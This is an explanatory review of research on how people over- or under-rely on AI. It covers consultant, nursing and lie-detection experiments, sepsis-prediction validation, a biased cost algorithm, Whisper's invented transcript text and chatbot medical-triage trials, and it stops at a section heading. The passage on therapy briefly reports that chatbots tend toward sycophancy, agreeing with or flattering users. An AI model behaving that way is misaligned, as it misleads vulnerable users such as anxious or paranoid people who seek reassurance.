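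Another experiment tested whether feedback corrects this habit. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each type. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would yield the most correct answers, an average of 14.4 out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

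Of the 59 participants who worked with a humanlike AI, 34% used it for both tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with a mathematical model in which people rank humans and AI on a single scale of ability. Someone who does this and sees the AI beat people at hard problems will conclude that it is also better at easy ones. Under that assumption, using the AI for only one task is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one.

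The humanlike AI had a name, its answers appeared as though someone were typing them, and the instructions described it as an active agent. The researchers showed another 58 participants an AI that performed identically but was presented as a neutral "black box". Only 15% of this group gave the AI everything, and 73% chose the best plan, compared with 55% in the humanlike group. The groups were small, but the result suggests that presentation can affect which tasks people hand over, even after 60 decisions with immediate feedback.

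A product name such as "Autopilot", which regulators have criticised, might have a similar effect by suggesting that a car can do everything a driver does. This experiment is only indirect evidence for that, because Dreyfuss and Raux changed the name, the typing effect and the wording together, so the effect of the name alone is unknown. Their participants also learned of every failure immediately, whereas a driver may go for months without meeting a situation the car cannot handle.

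Projection can also discourage people from using a system that works. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. The mistakes were all equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. For instance, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is more understandable than one about brands of baby food, because it is at least about car seats.

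Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust in the chatbot, Dewey. Only 39% of them asked for a link to it instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. Just 1.3% of the first group went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second, though that is only about 6 people against 15. Because most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, this is under-reliance, which means rejecting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants.

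A more recent experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect on use. 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But participants bid only slightly less after failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) than on complex ones (25 cents), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

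Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an AI that fails in ways a human wouldn't if the pattern is easy to see. Their participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then read a summary of the results, so the pattern was probably clearer than it would be in ordinary use. The two teams also measured different things, as Dreyfuss and Raux mostly asked what people believed. On a similar question, Anthis and colleagues did find that failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than failures on harder diagrams did.

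The bids also varied little with the number of failures. A risk-neutral person should have bid up to 45 cents if they expected the tool to succeed nine times out of ten, and up to 25 cents if they expected five out of ten. The actual bids differed by only 6 cents, rather than 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool. Even so, those who had seen a good tool seem to have undervalued it by much more than those who had seen a poor one.

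### Consultants on a task that GPT-4 got wrong

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small rewards. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, instead tested professionals on the kind of work they do every day. In 2023, they randomly assigned 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

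About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 30% higher. The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers and the firm had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without considerable human guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with insiders contained details that changed the answer.

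| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Graders' score for coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI were wrong more often, but graders who did not know the right answer rated their recommendations as more coherent, whether or not they were correct. In an office, this would make mistakes harder for a manager to catch, because a muddled argument is often the first sign of a flawed analysis.

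The introduction to prompting, which taught people how to get more out of the tool, did not help and may have done harm, although the difference between the two AI groups is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Consultants who received it may have felt surer of the results, and they spent less time on the case.

The average fall of 19 percentage points comes from a single case that the researchers had tested beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would struggle, so it doesn't estimate how often AI misleads consultants. No consultant did both the shoe tasks and the brand case, so the trial can't show that success on one task caused misplaced trust on the other. It does show that consultants, most of whom would have solved the case alone, did worse with a tool whose answers they did not have to use. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the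 failure to over-reliance. The shorter working times fit that explanation, and the firm's encouragement to use the tool may have contributed.

A current model might well spot the clues in the interview notes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that any given task may become possible with a new model. This makes the models' limits harder to learn, because what a consultant learned about last year's model may no longer be true of this year's.

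### When experience does not correct the impression

People do not always learn an AI tool's limits by using it for real work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a trial by METR in which experienced open-source developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer when they used the tools on their own projects, and afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them time. Coding tools have improved greatly since that trial in early 2025, so the slowdown may have disappeared.

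Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to study how such misjudgements affect performance as AI improves. In their model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project, and puts in less when the AI seems more capable. A better AI always improves the pair's joint performance if the worker judges it correctly, but can reduce it if the worker overestimates the AI.

A more accurate AI system can make the finished work worse by leading people to check it less. Suppose a translation program makes 10 serious errors in 100 pages, and an editor who reads every page catches 8 of them, leaving 2. A new version makes only 4 errors, but the editor believes that it hardly ever goes wrong and reads one page in four. The editor catches about 1 error, so 3 remain, one more than before. In Qi and Wang's model, the worker spends the saved time on additional projects, but total output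 can still fall.

Underestimating the AI does less damage in their model. Performance still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly, because the worker keeps putting in effort that is no longer necessary. The model describes an idealised worker, so we cannot use it to estimate how common either mistake is. It also leaves out cases in which doubt itself causes harm, such as when a doctor ignores a correct warning.

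### Whether a supervisor catches the error

Many organisations assume that a system can safely make occasional errors because a trained person makes the final decision. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, tested that assumption with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who later needed emergency care and low concern for the others.

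The participants worked under four conditions. In one they had no AI. In another the AI gave a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. In a third the AI marked the data that seemed relevant to the patient's condition, and in the last they had both the percentage and the markings.

When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Performance could fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose participants without AI rated emergencies 4 points higher on average than other cases. A 100% fall would reduce that gap to zero, and a larger fall would mean they worried more about the patients who were not in danger.

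The AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone, so they should have been able to correct its mistakes. But when they saw a misleading prediction for one of these cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Morey and colleagues attribute this to the prediction changing how participants interpreted the patient's data, not to laziness or a decision to defer to the AI.

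Showing the relevant data alongside the percentage made little difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which outweighed everything else on the screen, even data that did not support it. This is a problem for the common proposal that an AI should explain itself so that people can check it. The result may be partly due to this display, and people might have paid more attention to the explanation if the prediction had been less prominent.

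These figures describe only the best and worst predictions, so they don't mean that AI harmed the participants' work overall. If every prediction either raised performance by 60% or lowered it by 108%, the midpoints for the best and worst predictions, AI would raise average performance as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were misleading. A system used as designed might stay well below that level. If a hospital used it on patients of a kind it was not built for, the share could rise above 36%, and the red bar would look just as certain. Morey and colleagues add that an average is the wrong measure where a single mistake can be fatal, because slightly better ratings for several patients do not make up for one missed emergency.

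Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether qualified staff are better at resisting misleading predictions. Studies of qualified doctors suggest that they can be misled too. Qi and Wang cite Bernstein and colleagues (2023), who found that wrong AI outputs led radiologists to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They also cite Yu and colleagues (2024), who found that AI help affected radiologists differently and made some of them perform worse.

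A good system does not guarantee an improvement either. Dreyfuss and Raux describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists received high-quality AI predictions. Their diagnoses did not become more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. This failure differs from the nurses' because the radiologists had a useful second opinion and did not benefit from it.

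### Overruling an AI that is right

People sometimes reject AI judgments they should accept, so making them more sceptical may not always be the right remedy. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which members of the public judged whether short written accounts, for example of a car accident or a stay in hospital, were true. With each account, participants saw the verdict of a supposed lie-detection program and how confident it was. The program was fictitious, and the researchers had set its accuracy at either 54% or 89%. They analysed the answers of 373 people.

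With the accurate program, participants moved its accusations of lying an average of 17 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale, but moved its verdicts of "truthful" only about 3 points towards "lie". These changes made the judgements less accurate. Given one true account and one false one, the program alone would rank them correctly 90% of the time, compared with 76% for participants who had its help. With the inaccurate program, participants (57%) and the program alone (54%) were both close to guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose.

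Participants also departed further from the program's accusations when it was more confident. The scale could explain part of this, because a confident verdict lies near the end, which leaves more room to move away from it, and a person who halves every score changes the extreme ones most. But the changes grew with confidence only for accusations, not for verdicts of "truthful", so the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Loconte and colleagues point out that people normally assume others are honest and that calling someone a liar has bad social consequences. Participants who rated their own judgement above the program's departed further from its verdicts, although decades of research have found that untrained people detect lies no better than chance.

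Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in which some participants could choose whether to see an AI lie detector's verdict and others saw it automatically. Those who chose to see it were more likely to follow its accusations than those who saw it automatically. People who use a system for something it was not built for have usually sought it out, so experiments that give participants a tool may understate how much such people will trust it.

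The nursing and lie-detection results are compatible, because neither group could tell good outputs from bad ones well enough. The nursing participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, and the people judging lies changed verdicts that were mostly right. When people cannot tell the difference, asking them to trust a system less can do as much damage as asking them to trust it more.

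Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 right. A supervisor who can't tell which are wrong, but feels obliged to intervene, reverses 20 of them at random. On average, this makes 16 right decisions wrong and corrects 4 wrong ones, which leaves 68 right. Reversals improve the total only if more than half of the reversed decisions were wrong. A supervisor therefore needs some information that the system lacks, such as what they learn from examining the patient or phoning the applicant's last employer.

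### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in most of these experiments rated cases on a screen, with no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. A nurse on a ward can see that a patient with a low-risk score is sweating and confused, and so has a reason to doubt the score. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how often trained staff would follow a wrong prediction.

Other features of the experiments may make people look more careful than they are. To learn anything from ten cases, researchers have to include several mistakes, so participants see errors far more often than staff who use a good system every day. Staff may stop checking after months without a serious error, an effect that an hour-long experiment cannot measure. Qi and Wang cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the harder it is to give people an incentive to stay vigilant.

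Staff also have more time to learn how a particular tool behaves, but they can learn this only if they find out when it was wrong. Nurses often do, because they see whether patients deteriorate or recover. A recruiter who rejects applicants on a program's advice never learns how they would have performed in the job, so the recruiter might know very little about the program's mistakes even after using it for ten years.

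Professional incentives are another difference, and the trial with consultants came closest to including them. Performance could affect the consultants' bonuses, and all but the bottom 5% received recognition for honest effort. Those using GPT-4 still followed it to the wrong answer more often than those working without it got the answer wrong. The consultants were early in their careers, however, and more senior ones might have been more suspicious. Morey and colleagues state that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. If so, an employer cannot solve the problem just by having its most experienced staff supervise the AI.

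The nurses and the people judging lies also did not decide whether the tool suited the task. In a workplace, a manager who never sees individual cases often makes that decision, and an experiment on staff who do see them cannot show how the manager judged what the system could do.

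## Tests of medical software outside its design conditions

Hospital managers choosing medical software usually start with the maker's own test results. External validation, which tests the system on people or places other than those used to build it, can show whether those results hold elsewhere. Hospitals commonly install software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, without checking it on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

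### How external validation works

A maker typically trains a model on records from a few hospitals and holds some back for testing. The held-back patients are new to the model, but they had the same doctors, laboratories and record-keeping as the patients it learned from. Suppose doctors at those hospitals order a certain blood test only when they suspect an infection. The model can learn to treat the order as a warning sign, and it will do well on the held-back records. At a hospital that gives everyone the test, the order is no evidence of infection. *Risk of AI in Healthcare* (Muley, Muzumdar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for diagnosing pneumonia that was highly accurate at the two American hospitals that supplied its data and considerably less accurate at a third.

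For an external validation, researchers take patients from a hospital whose data was not used to develop the model, work out from the full records who had the condition, and compare this with the model's output at the time. They can use old records or run the model silently, without showing its output to staff. If doctors saw the model's alerts, they might treat patients differently, which could change who appears to have had the condition.

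Researchers often summarise the result as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Hospital staff cannot tell from the AUC how many false alarms to expect, so *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in this field, also calls for reporting the sensitivity and positive predictive value at the alert thresholds that hospitals would use.

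### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model produced alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. About 5.4% of patients without an alert had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so the absence of an alert gave doctors very little reassurance.

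Epic and the University of Michigan researchers reported different accuracy for Epic's sepsis model largely because they counted different things as correct predictions. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by recognising patients whom doctors had already started to treat. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition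 that meant little to hospitals or patients.

The same version did no better in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. Of the flagged patients, 7.6% developed sepsis within six hours of an alert. Over the whole hospital stay the figure was 31.4%, but in half of those cases the alert came after the sepsis had begun. A hospital could report either figure as the share of correct alerts, but only the first is a useful measure of early warning.

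In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

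| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital could miss many sepsis cases by copying another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. MetroHealth's model was the best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

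These results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using their scores. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, showed how much measured performance depends on the method of counting. They ran the second version of the sepsis model silently, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted by patient, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for each true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a prediction, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

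Suppose a patient sets off false alarms on Monday and Tuesday and develops sepsis on Friday. The count by patient uses only the highest score in the eight hours before the sepsis began, so it leaves out the earlier alarms, although nurses had to deal with them. The hourly count includes those alarms, but it also treats an alert ten hours before sepsis as false, even if the alert helped a doctor prepare.

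Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the number staff receive. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, little better than guessing. They think an early false alarm often silenced a later, correct one. A hospital that changes when alerts appear therefore needs to test the new timing as well as the model.

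Hospitals used the first version for the purpose Epic sold it for, so the Michigan result mainly shows poor performance at the intended task. Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that their Houston patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and poorer, differed from those Epic had used, but they did not compare the model's accuracy between groups. A hospital would be misapplying the model if it let the model decide whom doctors examine for sepsis, since the model is meant to add to their judgement.

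None of these studies measured whether patients died or suffered because of the model. A missed alert does no harm if a doctor has already recognised the sepsis, and a false one may waste only a few minutes. The danger to patients is an inference from the missed cases and from staff's tendency to ignore frequent false alarms. The concern is still current because Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were using the original version in August 2025.

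### The algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so many health systems use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Makers usually keep the details of such products private, but the researchers could see the inputs, the scores and what happened to the patients.

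The software used insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients in the rest of the top 45%.

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5%, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But the score underestimated Black patients' need relative to White patients'. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than White patients' 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes all reduce the care that Black patients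 receive.

People who see doctors less often may have fewer illnesses on record, so a count of diagnoses could understate the gap. The researchers therefore also looked at test results and found that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

To estimate how many people the software had passed over, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new model could not be expected to raise it as much, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not known when a model makes its predictions.

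Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same kinds of data to predict different targets. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
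| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it identified. The new model was better at finding ill patients, though less accurate at finding those with high costs.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new prediction target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the rest of the method unchanged.

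Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have raised it to 26.9%. Some administrative rules affected who could join, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall.

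The software's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, and the hospital used it for that. The maker's mistake was to use cost as a proxy for those needs, so this too is poor performance at the intended task, not a misapplication of a cost forecast. An insurer could reasonably use the same scores to plan next year's budget. Obermeyer and colleagues showed an ethical and social harm directly, since sicker Black patients had less access to extra care than healthier White ones. They did not track whether the people who missed out suffered worse health, so physical harm is plausible but only inferred.

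### Whisper in the consulting room

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, turns recorded speech into text. Its *Model Card* recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends testing it in any particular setting before using it there. The company Nabla trained Whisper further on medical language and built a product that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. Burke and Schellmann reported in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (2024) that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the product by October 2024. Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

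The transcription system Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody spoke. Most transcription errors instead replace a word with a similar one, and a reader can often guess what the speaker meant. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper added text to 13,140 short clips from research interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the clips through Whisper twice in spring 2023, looked for passages that differed between the two runs, and checked these by hand.

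They found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%, and judged 38% of the inventions harmful. Some described violence, while others contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or thanked viewers for watching. In one transcript, Whisper invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that appeared identically in both runs.

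The clips averaged ten seconds, so a rate of about 1% per clip adds up over a longer recording. A 15-minute appointment contains 90 such clips. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 60% of appointments would include some. This may explain why a researcher quoted by Burke and Schellmann found inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, which last much longer than the clips. The 60% figure is not an estimate for Nabla's product, which uses a modified model, and inventions may be concentrated in a few difficult recordings.

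Whisper improved soon afterwards. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, it invented text in only 12. Chance cannot explain the drop, because Whisper had invented text in 125 of the clips in both earlier runs. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies invented nothing comparable on the same clips, so the recordings could be transcribed without such errors. But the researchers had selected these clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison does not show how often the other services invent text on other recordings.

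Pauses seem to be part of the cause. Silence and background noise made up 41% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for other speakers. When the researchers matched the groups by age, education and other characteristics, 1.8% of clips from speakers with aphasia led to inventions, compared with 1.1% for other speakers. Medical appointments also have long pauses, for instance while a doctor listens to a patient's chest or types.

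Later researchers tested Whisper on recordings with no speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reported that a newer version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of the recordings, a figure cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same version on their own recordings. They reduced this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, with only a small loss of accuracy on speech.

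The difference between 40.3% and 86.9% suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of recordings. Neither figure applies directly to a medical visit, which is mostly speech, or to a clinical product with its own safeguards. But the figures show that the problem persisted after the improvements of 2023.

Nabla knew of the problem and had added safeguards. According to Techyes (2024), the company said that a language model checks each transcript and keeps only facts for which it finds definitive proof, and that users had never reported invented text as a significant issue. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reports that Nabla also uses clinicians' corrections to their notes to detect errors.

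Users' reports and corrections cover only the errors that somebody notices. A doctor who reads the note straight after the visit would probably spot an invented drug but could easily miss a plausible extra symptom. Nabla also deleted the audio, for what it called data safety reasons, so nobody could later compare a suspicious note with the recording.

The use of Whisper in hospitals is the clearest misapplication of the three cases, but the label fits Nabla's decision better than the doctors' conduct. OpenAI built Whisper to transcribe speech. Nabla used it in a new setting where its transcripts matter more, since other clinicians may base treatment on the resulting notes. The doctors were using a product that Nabla had designed for medical visits.

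Nabla could argue that a draft a doctor must approve is not a "decision-making context", and OpenAI's wording allows that reading. A convincing defence would need a test of the finished product against recordings of real visits. Burke and Schellmann found no patient injured by an invented sentence, but they note that the effects are hard to discover because appointments are confidential. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two investigations are not fully independent.

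### Off-label use of imaging software

The intended use of software that reads medical scans is easier to identify, because the product's label states the specific clinical task and population for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it. Any other use is off-label. For example, if the label covers finding lung tumours in adults, a radiologist who runs the software on a child's scan or uses it to look for pneumonia is using it off-label.

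Off-label use fits the definition of misapplication, but it is not always a mistake. Whitney and colleagues argue that off-label use of imaging AI can be medically and ethically problematic, but that a complete ban could deprive patients of real benefits. There may be no authorised product for children with a rare disease, and software built for adults might still help their radiologist. Whitney and colleagues want makers, hospitals, clinicians and patients to share responsibility for deciding in advance which off-label uses are acceptable.

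This argument concerns how to manage off-label use, and it does not establish how common the practice is or how many patients it harms. Counting how often hospitals run the software would not establish this either. Researchers would need to compare the patient and clinical question behind each scan with the product's label, then check the output against the eventual diagnosis. They would also need to record what the radiologist did with the output, because software authorised only to give a second opinion is used off-label if nobody forms a first opinion, even when the scan is of the right kind.

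## Studies and complaints about general chatbots used for health and therapy

A general chatbot has no label listing the diseases and patients it is for, so people decide what to ask it about their health. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients, cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

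That decision is a form of triage, which means working out what care a person needs and how soon. If a chatbot understates a problem, the patient may wait too long, and if it overstates one, a healthy person may spend the night in an emergency department. A model can do very well in medical exams and still be bad at triage, because the exam questions leave out much of what triage involves.

### What exam questions leave out

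The examiner who writes an exam question about a patient chooses which facts to include, but a person at home has to choose them without knowing which ones matter. Suppose a man feels tightness in his chest whenever he climbs the stairs, then feels it once after dinner and asks a chatbot what to take for heartburn. A doctor would ask when the pain comes on and what makes it stop. A chatbot that answers the question as he put it may suggest an antacid, which is sensible advice if he really has heartburn.

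*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, which means asking about the patient's symptoms and past health. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

Therapy adds another difficulty because a therapist must sometimes withhold the agreement or reassurance a client wants. A client who believes his colleagues are plotting against him may want the therapist to agree. Someone with an obsessive fear of illness may ask for reassurance many times a day, and getting it every time tends to keep the fear going. Chatbots tend to agree with users or flatter them, which is called sycophancy and does little harm when the user wants help with a birthday speech. They do this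 partly because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them.

### The Oxford-led trial

The best evidence on how people fare when they use chatbots for medical advice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026. The trial recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios to role-play, such as that of a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

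Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four others drew up the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

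| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, participants using the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate somewhat under half. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all these answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

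On average, the models in the table named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario and in about 69% when they had only what participants told them, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

Part of the second loss happened because participants kept fewer suggestions than they received. The chatbots named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct, and participants listed 1.3, 39% of them correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the correct ones. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

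Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains but left out details such as their location and frequency. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

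The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Reports of the trial usually stress the fall from 95% to 34% in naming a condition. Choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient's safety, and accuracy there fell less, from 56% for the models alone to about 44% at best for their users. Much of that poor performance came from the models themselves. The scoring was also strict. Going to an emergency department when the doctors would have called an ambulance counted as an error, the same as staying at home.

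The participants were not ill. They left out details they had in front of them, perhaps because little depended on the result. A patient in pain would take more care but might also be frightened, and would have no written summary to consult. It is hard to say whether these differences would improve or worsen the results.

The trial also tested two cheaper ways to check a medical chatbot. The first asked the models 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The second used another language model to play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A maker that relies on either method may therefore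 miss problems its customers will have.

### Newer models and chatbots that ask questions

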